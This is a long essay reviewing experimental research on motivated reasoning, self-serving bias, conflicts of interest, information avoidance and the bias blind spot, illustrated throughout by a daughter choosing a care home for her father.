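On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person can't expect evidence to raise her credence in a claim on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. Dorst thinks this fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how she should respond to it. He compares searching for a flaw to a puzzle in which someone sees a few letters with gaps between them and must judge whether they can form a word. If she finds a word, she knows the answer is yes. If she doesn't, there may not be one or she may have missed it, so she should stay near 50%. Her credence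 that there is a word rises a lot when she finds one and falls only a little when she doesn't, and on average it goes up.

In one of Dorst's models, a reader gives a claim a 25% chance of being true and looks for a flaw in a study that supports it. She thinks the study has a 50% chance of being flawed. The claim is 20% likely if the study is flawed and 30% likely if it isn't, and she has a 50% chance of spotting any flaw. After the search, her credence in the claim should average about 24.2%. The drop is small, but Dorst also simulated people who made hundreds of searches, each time examining the study they expected to learn the most from. The opinions of people who were better at finding flaws on one side steadily diverged from those of people who were better at finding them on the other.

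Critics reject the idea that a rational person could predict her own change of mind. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the objection with a bet. Suppose you value a bet at 50 cents but expect that in a moment you will, on average, value it at less than 49 cents. Why would you refuse to sell it for 49 cents now? Dorst maintains that nobody could exploit the kind of updating he describes by constructing a set of bets on which the reasoner is sure to lose.

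Even if Dorst is right, wishes could still affect what people believe. He allows that practical interests may influence which study a person chooses to examine, and argues only that the examination itself is rational. He also accepts that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she examined both sides equally. His argument does little to help the daughter's father, since each of her searches could be sensible and still leave her with the wrong view of the homes.

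### Messages that carry no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) separated the effect of a wish from that of an earlier belief. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, most of them on politically sensitive subjects. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, as 54 per million and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it was the truthful one. Better estimates gave them a better chance of winning $10.

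A fair reasoner can learn nothing about the source from such a message. A participant who has just said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her number should think that the truthful source and the lying source each have a 50% chance of telling her "higher". The message should therefore not change her estimate of whether the source is truthful, whatever her politics and however strong her earlier beliefs.

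Participants thought that messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages favouring the other party, with a standard error of 0.6 points, so the gap was almost certainly not due to chance. It was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics. Participants' trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler found the same effect with new participants a year later in a preregistered replication, for which he recorded his plan before collecting the data.

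If the 9 points were spread evenly around 50%, wanting a message to be true had about the same influence as evidence that is 1.2 times as probable if the message is true as if it is false. This is a small effect, since the clean entrance hall had a ratio of about 1.1 for the daughter who stood to gain nothing. But if every message a person reads has this effect on her, it could add up to a large change in her beliefs.

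Participants also trusted the lying source more than the truthful one on political questions, because their wishes had skewed their guesses. Someone who wants a number to be high will probably guess too high. She then hears from the lying source that the answer is even higher, which she is glad to hear, and from the truthful source that it is lower.

The design's weak point is that it relies on people to report their middle estimate correctly. If a Republican typed 50 but suspected the answer was above 50, a message of "higher" would give her a fair reason to trust the source. Thaler rewarded participants for reporting accurately, and his checks suggest that such errors don't explain the result.

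### Paying people to prefer an answer

Thaler relied on political loyalties his participants already had. In experiments closer to the daughter's situation, other economists create a wish by paying participants more if a particular answer is true. Guy Mayraz found in 2011 that randomly assigned payments shifted beliefs towards the more profitable answer, but Kai Barron found in 2021 that people updated roughly as Bayesians would, with no significant preference for good news.

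Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, suggests that the effect of wishes on reasoning depends on how a person deals with evidence with more than one explanation. A computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and showed participants the colour of a ball from it. They didn't know which of two carts the urn came from. The carts held different mixtures of balls, so the same colour could point to X in one cart and to Y in the other. In one part of the experiment, participants earned the same amount whichever urn the computer had picked, and in the other they earned more if it was X.

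The prospect of more money raised participants' average belief in X by 1.7 percentage points. It moved beliefs by only 0.5 points among the more than 60% who had reasoned roughly as Bayesians when the payments were equal, giving weight to both carts. It moved beliefs by 8.4 points among the about 17% who had picked the cart that best fitted the colour they saw and ignored the other.

A wish can distort a judgement more when someone settles on one explanation than when she weighs both. Suppose a daughter visiting a care home finds the residents' lounge very quiet. If the residents are quiet because they are content, the home is 80% likely to be good, and if they are quiet because the staff sedate them, it is 30% likely to be good. If she gives the two explanations equal weight, her credence that the home is good is 55%. A wish that makes her give the happy explanation a weight of 55% instead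 of 50% raises her credence only to 57.5%. But if she settles on whichever explanation seems better, the same small shift in weight could move her credence from 30% to 80%.

Qiao finished this working paper in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it. The proportion of participants who relied on one explanation also depends on the statistical model. In one version it rises to about a third, though the difference between the two groups remains.

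### Changing the order of the information

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) used more realistic material than Thaler's messages or balls drawn from urns, and looked at the order in which people received it. A fair reasoner should reach the same view from the same facts, whatever order they come in. But a wish can bias only how a person interprets what she reads after forming it.

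Little and Nunnari ran two preregistered experiments with real American ballot propositions. In one, participants read a reason for or against a proposition and learned which party's supporters endorsed it, with half learning about the endorsement first. They behaved in many ways like the participants in older studies, and in an older design they would have looked like motivated reasoners. They found reasons more persuasive when these agreed with what they already thought, and an endorsement from their own party changed how they meant to vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order.

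In the other experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Some participants learned their side only after reading the information. In this group, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those assigned to argue against it. Among participants who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people believe and mainly occurs when people are arguing.

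This is difficult to reconcile with Thaler, whose participants weren't arguing with anyone. The choice of topics may explain the difference. Little and Nunnari chose propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so participants may not have cared much whether their own party was right. Thaler chose subjects such as gun laws and immigration, on which American parties are bitterly divided. Little and Nunnari could therefore have found no effect of a weak wish even if strong wishes have a clear effect. If the daughter has told her brother before the first visit that she will argue for the cheaper home, she is in the same position as the participants who knew their side before they read anything.

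Three other recent experiments separate wishes from earlier beliefs, at least in part. Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton compared how people respond to the same information when it is presented as a fact and as a hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari's review, people changed their beliefs less when it was presented as a fact, especially if it was unwelcome. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler found that people make mistakes in simple addition when the wrong total lets them believe something more pleasant. In a 2024 experiment that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Jared Celniker and Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then had participants judge the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgements. However, the experiment measured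 wishes rather than assigning them, and a person may support a policy because she believes it works.

### News about oneself

Most people would like to be clever, so economists have tested whether they learn more from good news about their intelligence than from bad. Participants typically take a test and estimate their chance of having scored in the top half. They then receive a signal they know is right, say, 75% of the time. A participant who starts at 50% should rise to 75% after a good signal and fall to 25% after a bad one. If she goes to 70% and 35% instead, she has moved 20 points for good news and 15 for bad, when she should have moved 25 for either.

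David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) and Markus Möbius and colleagues (2022) found that people responded more to good news than to bad, but Alexander Coutts (2019) did not. Coutts also gave people news about money and about matters in which they had no stake, and they updated in much the same way each time. This makes it risky to treat uneven updating as a sign of a wish. Thaler lists three experiments that found a stronger response to good news and five that didn't. He suspects that people in these experiments respond so weakly to any news that the smaller influence of a wish is hard to detect.

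The circumstances may matter too. Qiao cites an experiment by Christoph Drobner (2022) in which participants updated optimistically when they didn't expect to find out the truth straight away, but not when they did. The daughter never finds out how her father would have done in the other home. Qiao also reports conflicting results on ambiguity. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) found more wishful thinking when the evidence was more ambiguous, and only when people stood to lose something. Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) found that people favoured good news about themselves most when they knew exactly how reliable it was, and not at all when its reliability was ambiguous. The common view that ambiguity makes motivated reasoning easier is plausible, but the evidence for it is inconsistent.

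Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people's estimates of their own risks, such as the risk of a serious illness. Participants often revise an estimate more when they learn that the average risk is lower than they had estimated than when they learn that it is higher. Hutmacher and colleagues leave the dispute open, reporting that critics attribute this difference to a statistical artefact of the study design and that defenders of the finding have replied.

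People may also accept bad news when they hear it but forget it later. Florian Zimmermann (2020) gave participants feedback on an intelligence test. Both good and bad feedback changed their opinion of how well they had done. A month later the good feedback still had an effect, but the effect of the bad feedback had faded, and participants were worse at recalling it. Rewards for accuracy reduced the bias. If this is typical, experiments that measure beliefs right after the news will miss much of the distortion.

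It isn't clear how far this applies beyond feedback about oneself. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 1999 meta-analysis that found people remember information they agree with better than information they don't, but the effect was small and varied widely between studies. More recent work suggests that selective memory often has only a small effect. Little and Nunnari found no significant effect on memory even among participants who were preparing to argue, perhaps because people sometimes need to remember an unwelcome fact to argue against it. The daughter doesn't need to remember a bad impression of the cheaper home if nobody will ask her about it, but she will need to remember the inspectors' report if her brother has read it.

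### How strong is the case?

It is well established that people judge evidence more favourably when it agrees with what they believe and want. Hutmacher and colleagues say that researchers have replicated this repeatedly with different materials and measures, though they would like more systematic replications of the core findings. There is also good evidence that wishes cause part of the effect. Thaler designed his experiment so that earlier beliefs could not explain the result, and Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people a side to argue. Tappin and colleagues argue that many of the experiments cited as evidence that motivation affects reasoning can't show that it does, though they don't deny the effect itself.

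The size of the effect is much less certain. Thaler's gap was 9 points and Qiao's average was 1.7. These participants had only a few dollars or a mild loyalty at stake, so an inheritance might not have an equally small effect. Qiao's small average also hid large differences between people. Researchers disagree about whether skill in reasoning makes a person less biased or more biased.

The evidence on other points is mixed. Experiments conflict on whether people learn more from good news about themselves than from bad, and on whether party loyalty is enough to bias someone who isn't arguing. Zimmermann's finding about memory for bad feedback is persuasive, but researchers haven't shown that selective memory is important in general.

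The claim that unwelcome evidence usually makes people more extreme is doubtful. Being harder on one side's evidence also doesn't show that someone is swayed by a wish, since a fair reasoner with different beliefs would do the same. Hutmacher and colleagues add that many experiments have no standard for an unbiased answer. If one person rates a study 3 out of 7 and another rates it 5, it may be impossible to say which rating is right.

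So the daughter's brother can't conclude that the inheritance has influenced her just because she finds more fault with the expensive home. It would help him to know what she thought of the two homes before she saw their prices. If she already preferred the cheaper one when she knew only its name and address, the inheritance is a less likely explanation for how she judged the later information.

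## What does a personal stake do to judgements made on behalf of others?

Most participants in these experiments were judging for themselves, and a wrong answer cost them a few dollars at worst. The daughter is choosing for her father, who would suffer the consequences if she made a mistake.

She could come to choose the worse home for him in three ways. She may be deliberately selfish, knowing that the cheaper home is worse and lying about it. Her belief may be distorted, so that she sincerely thinks the homes are equally good but wouldn't think so if she had nothing to inherit. Or she may be avoiding information, and not know what the inspectors' follow-up found because she has never opened the email. These explanations can overlap, since someone who avoids a report may go on to believe the best, but each predicts different behaviour. A deliberately selfish person should answer honestly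 in private if honesty is rewarded, while someone with a distorted belief will give the same wrong answer whoever is listening. Someone who avoids information should behave better once she has it.

### A lawsuit over a motorcycle accident

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. Both knew that they had the same pages and that a real judge had read them and decided on an award. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award, earning a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair.

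The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never agreed, the driver paid the $30,560 the judge had awarded.

Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony. In these pairs, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,500 higher than the drivers, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles only after reading the testimony and guessing. The future motorcyclists guessed about $7,000 higher than the future drivers, a gap that could be due to chance, and only 6% of these pairs failed to settle.

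The order matters because everyone had the same stake by the time they negotiated. A motorcyclist who learned her role late had as much to gain from a high settlement, and as much reason to bluff, as one who learned it early. If deliberate selfishness had caused the failures to settle, they should have been equally common in both groups. The groups differed in whether they knew, while reading, which answer they wanted. The economist David Autor explains the reasoning behind the design in his lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). He says it is easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

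In earlier experiments, the pairs with the biggest gap between their guesses were the least likely to settle, but that may have been because stubborn people both guess in their own favour and refuse to compromise. This design also deals with that objection, because the researchers decided who learned their role early, so each group should have had about the same number of stubborn people.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment with the same kind of dispute. Participants on each side recalled more of the arguments that favoured them, and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. In a later experiment, reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), some participants were asked to write down the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The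 average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 in this group and $21,800 among the rest. Writing the list didn't change what anyone stood to gain, so it would be odd for it to narrow the gap if participants were just pretending. It makes more sense if they had neglected the evidence against them.

The effect may be smaller than it was in the original experiment. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis that took account of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. That verdict is generous,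 and although the direction of the effect is plausible, the gap between 28% and 6% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

### Judging for a client

Unlike the people playing the motorcyclist, who wanted money for themselves, a lawyer argues for someone else and may not care who is right. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested whether that protects her judgement, using a classroom exercise with 391 law students. Each student argued for the government, argued for the defendant or acted as the judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, and none chose their role. Afterwards they anonymously predicted who would win in the real court.

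More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win. Fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant did, and the students playing judges fell in between. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Since nobody knew how the court would rule, Spamann couldn't call any one prediction biased. But being told to argue for the government is not evidence that the government is right, so the groups' predictions should have been similar on average. Reminding the students that they were now giving their opinions as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

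Spamann doubts that this should be called motivated reasoning, because the students had given up their roles by the time they made their predictions and no longer had a reason to favour either side. They may just have been trying to fit the evidence together into one consistent story. The doubt is fair, but the timing doesn't settle it, because a student who wanted to win while she was reading could have formed a slanted view then and kept it after she stopped caring.

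Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can put such a view aside when they are paid to. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company. The agents first advised their clients openly on its value. Each agent then wrote a report that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if the value they gave in this report was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors.

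The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Unlike one-sided public advice, these private figures are hard to explain as deliberate selfishness, because an agent who knew the fair value would have lost money by misreporting it.

A reward larger than $3, which might make people think harder, does not always remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that Engel and Glöckner offered students €100 for correctly predicting the ruling in a mock criminal case, and those who had played the prosecutor or the defence lawyer still leaned towards their own side. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2014) also describe an experiment in which participants investigated a case of university cheating for either the university or the student. They were biased even though the researchers had told them to be fair and objective.

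The agents may also have been biased for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. They had seen their client's valuation before giving their own, and people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just considered. Moore and colleagues checked for this, and the side an agent was on still affected the agent's valuation after they allowed for the client's figure. The agents had also just spent time thinking of arguments for one side, and those arguments would have come to mind first when they tried to be impartial. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of wanting the client to do well.

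The researchers expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased. Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and others hoped the client would reward them with more work. These arrangements made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, favoured their client's side. In another experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents' private valuations averaged $16.5 million and buyers' agents' averaged $11.3 million. Getting to know the client made no significant difference.

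Money may still matter. The experiment on pay had only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and payment, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. But loyalty was evidently enough to produce a bias without money. If the daughter's brother hired a lawyer on a fixed fee to argue for the expensive home, he shouldn't treat the lawyer's private opinion as neutral.

The agents in the experiment on pay were partly aware that their role had affected their valuations. On average, sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the almost $8 million gap between the two groups' valuations.

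### Auditors, trial lawyers and school boards

Moore and colleagues also ran an experiment with 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group. They also valued the accounts more favourably, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

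An 8-point difference is modest, but the study's conditions made one less likely to appear. There was no real client, and the participants had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Actual disputes show the same pattern, though the causes are harder to identify. Stark and Milyavsky describe a 2008 study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, which compared the verdicts with the last settlement offers. In 61% of cases the plaintiff had turned down an offer better than the result at trial, and in 24% the defendant had. The plaintiffs' mistakes cost them $43,100 on average, and the defendants' mistakes cost them $1.14 million.

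These figures probably exaggerate how often people overrate their own case, because disputes that both sides judge sensibly tend to settle before trial. A plaintiff may also have known the odds and gambled. When other researchers asked lawyers to predict the outcomes of their own cases, the predictions favoured the lawyers' own side, but Spamann points out that practising lawyers have some choice about whom they represent. A lawyer may have joined a side because she already thought it was right.

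*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides compare local salaries with those in districts they judge to be similar. The researchers found that each side tended to choose districts that favoured its own position, and that differences between the two sides' choices were associated with breakdowns in negotiation. Autor notes that negotiators may have been making strategic statements, so a union official who listed only well-paid districts may or may not have believed they were the most similar.

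In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use "moral seduction" to describe a gradual process that leaves professionals unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This is an account of distorted belief, and the private valuations support it better than the field studies do, because an auditor's approval of bad accounts to keep a client looks the same whether the auditor is sincere or lying.

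### Learning about the commission first

Suppose the daughter consults an adviser who helps families choose care homes, and the cheaper home pays the adviser a commission for each new resident. Economists have studied similar conflicts of interest in financial advice. In *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving*, Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche (2017) had participants advise less informed clients on three investments. They designed the riskiest investment to appeal only to people who enjoy taking risks. When advisers earned a bonus for recommending it, half did, compared with 4% of advisers without a bonus.

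Chen and Gesche then removed the bonus and asked for a second recommendation on the same investments. Advisers who had been offered the bonus were still almost six times as likely to recommend the riskiest investment as those who had never been offered it. They were also more likely to choose it for themselves. Selfishness could explain their first recommendation, but not the second, because they no longer stood to earn a bonus.

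Chen and Gesche suggest that advisers want to think of themselves as people who can't be bought. An adviser who recommended the risky investment for the bonus, then changed her recommendation once the bonus was gone, would have to admit to herself that the money had swayed her. She can avoid this by sticking to her advice. Some advisers may have repeated themselves just to look consistent to the researchers, but that is a less convincing reason for putting their own money into an investment they thought was bad.

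*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues, applies the design of the lawsuit experiment to advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they assessed the investments, and others learned about it after forming a view. Advisers who knew beforehand were more likely to recommend the investment that earned them the commission.

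The commission was worth the same in either order, so an adviser who cared only about money should have taken it in both. The difference suggests that many advisers would take the commission only if they could think their advice was reasonable. Advisers who knew about it from the start could assess the investments in a way that made recommending the one that paid it seem reasonable. Those who learned of it after deciding that the other investment was better would have had to go against their own opinion, which is harder to do without noticing.

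People who know this about themselves could protect their judgement by assessing the options before they see the commission. Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia tested whether people want to do this in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), a series of experiments with more than 9,000 participants. They let advisers choose whether to see the commission or the information about quality first. About 30% preferred to see the quality information first, which would make it harder to distort their beliefs. More than 40% preferred to see the commission first, even when they had to give up some money to do so.

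The researchers sometimes randomly assigned advisers the order they hadn't chosen, to separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each one. Advisers who wanted to limit their own bias gave less self-serving advice only if they got to assess quality first. Similarly, those who wanted to see the commission first gave more self-serving advice only if they did see it first.

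The choices suggest that a fair number of people foresee their own bias, at least roughly. Those who put off learning about their commission probably thought it might influence them. Some who preferred to see it first may just have been curious about their pay, but those who gave up money to do so probably had a further reason, and other participants who had to predict the effects of the order did so correctly. This is compatible with Moore and colleagues' finding that agents knew the direction of their bias but badly underestimated its size.

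If the daughter asked for the price lists before visiting the homes, that may mean nothing, since most people want to know what something costs before they look at it.

### Choosing not to know

Advisers who distort their beliefs still have to look at the evidence, and avoiding it is sometimes easier, as Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the basic version of their experiment, a participant could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them. About three quarters chose the equal split.

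In another version, the participant still knew that she would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what the stranger would get. There was a 50% chance that the payments were the same as before. Otherwise the stranger's payments were reversed, so that the $6 option gave the stranger $5 and the $5 option gave the stranger $1. She could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Over 40% of participants didn't click. When the payments were in fact the same as in the basic version, fewer than four in ten now chose the equal split.

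A participant who doesn't click to see the stranger's payments can easily defend the selfish choice. She can work out that the $6 option gives the stranger either $1 or $5 and the $5 option gives the other amount, so both average $3. As far as she can tell, taking the extra dollar costs the stranger nothing, and she isn't fooling herself about the odds. She did wrong by declining free information that could have shown her that the dollar would cost the stranger $4.

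Avoiding information therefore needs to be treated separately from the other two explanations. The participant has no distorted belief, since 50% is the right credence for someone who hasn't clicked. She isn't simply selfish either, because someone who cared only about money would also have taken the $6 in the basic version, where most people gave it up. The researchers use "moral wiggle room" to mean the freedom that not knowing gives to people who would act fairly if they knew the facts.

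Later research supports the finding, although the motive is less clear than it first seemed. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of experiments of this kind. On average, 40% of participants avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else, and people were about 16 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. But *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Christine Exley and Judd Kessler, 2023), which tested several thousand people, concluded that the wish to look or feel good explains much less of this avoidance than researchers had assumed. Some people may fail to click because they aren't paying attention. The stranger loses the same amount whatever the reason, but showing inattentive people the information may be enough to change their choice.

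The daughter's unopened email is similar, but her ignorance is less innocent. Participants who didn't click had no idea what the answer would be, whereas she had good reason to expect bad news after the first inspection report. If she then tells her brother that she "hasn't seen anything new", that is true only because she chose not to open the email.

### Risk as an excuse

Even someone who knows all the facts can use uncertainty about the benefit to others as a reason to keep money. People often give less to a charity when their donation might achieve nothing, and Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, found that this is partly an excuse and not only ordinary caution.

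Exley first worked out how much money for a charity each participant valued as much as a fixed sum for themselves, so that she could compare their attitudes to equally valuable risky payments to the charity and to themselves. When participants chose between a certain and a risky payment to the same recipient, they treated the two kinds of risk much alike. But when they had to choose between themselves and the charity, their attitudes to risk shifted in ways that left them with more money. They became more reluctant to accept a risky payment to the charity over certain money for themselves, and more willing to accept a risky payment to themselves over certain money for the charity.

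Avoidance of information can't explain this, because Exley told the participants the exact odds. They didn't need a false belief about those odds either. They changed how heavily they counted the risk against an option, and reasonable people differ about how much risk should count. A deliberately selfish participant could have kept the money without changing her attitude to risk, so the change suggests that people wanted to feel they had a reason to keep it.

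Suppose the expensive home offers physiotherapy that has a 50% chance of getting the daughter's father walking again. She may decide it isn't worth paying a lot for something that might not work, and plenty of people with nothing to inherit would agree. But if both homes cost the same and only one had the physiotherapy, she would probably think a 50% chance was a very good reason to choose it.

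## Can people tell when their own reasoning is biased?

If someone asked the daughter why she turned down the physiotherapy, she would say that it might not have worked. She would mean it, and it is a respectable reason. But she would be giving the reason that came to mind when she was asked, which may not be why she turned down the treatment.

### Explaining a choice after making it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and they explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. None of them mentioned position, and almost all said no when asked whether it could have influenced them.

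Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a choice usually haven't observed what produced it. They come up with a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way, much as a stranger would. The theory is often correct, but they could have reached it without noticing anything about their own minds.

Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may be the wrong answer to the question of why the shoppers chose the stockings they did. If the shoppers examined the stockings from left to right, found no real difference and took a slight liking to the last pair, "These felt nicer" would be a true report of the thought that led to the choice. Position would only be a cause of that thought. Other critics, including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argued that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a problem than when asked later.

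Both objections are fair, but they don't help the daughter much. A wish often influences reasoning without the person noticing, as the position of the stockings did. If wanting the cheaper home to be good made the friendly receptionist stick in her memory, then "the staff were friendly" accurately reports what she was thinking but omits the wish that brought it to mind.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will even explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds he used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected. Participants noticed about 13% of these swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something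 raised the figure to no more than 26%. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Explanations for the swapped faces were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices.

The researchers called this choice blindness. Critics point out that nothing depended on the choice and that participants may simply have forgotten which face they had picked. Participants could also reasonably assume that the experimenter had handed them the right photograph. And making up reasons for a choice they never made doesn't show that people also make up reasons for their real choices. In a later experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, participants noticed most of the swaps after an interviewer helped them go back over how they had chosen, so the failure isn't inevitable. But the original participants gave sincere and specific reasons that could not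 have produced their choices, and they couldn't tell these from their real reasons.

Cushman's proposal that rationalisation is useful on average could still be right, because an invented reason can improve later decisions without accurately explaining the earlier one. But such a reason won't help the daughter find out whether the money influenced her.

### The bias blind spot

People readily accept that bias is common, but they tend to rate themselves as less biased than others, which is called the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75.

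Students at a selective university might just have thought they reasoned better than most Americans. In a second survey, 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with average bias ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. In a third survey, 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport also considered themselves less biased than the other travellers.

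Surveys like these can show that a group is mistaken but not which members are, because any one traveller might really be less biased than average. Pronin and colleagues therefore ran another study to confront people with a bias they had probably just shown. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how the most accurate measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too generously, while the other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

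Some of those 60 may have been right. If the participants were typical of Stanford students, and "average" means the student in the middle, then up to 45 of the 91 could have been better than average. So at least 15 of the 60 were wrong to stand by their ratings. The number may be much higher, but the study can't establish it.

In one study, 20 pairs of students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The researchers made up the results, giving one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The researchers then described this self-serving tendency and asked the students how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students in these 15 pairs rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 on average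 and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

Nearly all of this gap came from high-scoring students, who gave themselves 3.67 and their partners 5.00. Low-scoring students gave themselves 3.40 and their partners 3.60. Bias may be easier to see in someone making excuses for a failure than in someone pleased with a success.

People with professional training also report more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. In one line of research, doctors thought that gifts from drug companies strongly influenced their colleagues but not themselves. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem in their field but much less so in their own work.

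The original studies were small, but the main result has held up. In 2021 another team published preregistered replications, the largest with 303 and 621 American adults. A smaller one used a class of Hong Kong students who already knew about biases in judgement. Across the samples, people rated themselves less biased than others by about 1.0 standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.33. This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. After reading about the tendency to rate oneself better than average, only 18% of the 621 Americans said they had overrated themselves.

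The replication also corrected one of the original findings. Pronin and colleagues had found no sign that people thought they were less prone than their classmates to failings that are easy to notice in oneself, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. With larger samples, people did claim to have fewer of these failings than others, but the difference was only 0.34 standard deviations. The original survey of 30 students was probably too small to detect it.

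### Why people see less bias in themselves

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. One is the introspection illusion, in which people trust introspection to reveal their own bias even though bias often leaves no trace in their thoughts. When the daughter asks herself whether the inheritance has influenced her, she searches her thoughts for greed and finds concern for her father. Her brother can't see her thoughts, so he looks at her actions and notices that she asked for the price lists first. The illusion would explain why the gap is smaller for procrastination, since a procrastinator can see the unfinished work on her desk.

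Another explanation is naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), start from the fact that other people's judgements often differ from one's own. If the daughter assumes she sees the cheaper home as it is, she has to explain why her brother sees it differently. She may decide that he feels guilty about living so far away. He could be attributing her view to the inheritance, and both could be right about the other.

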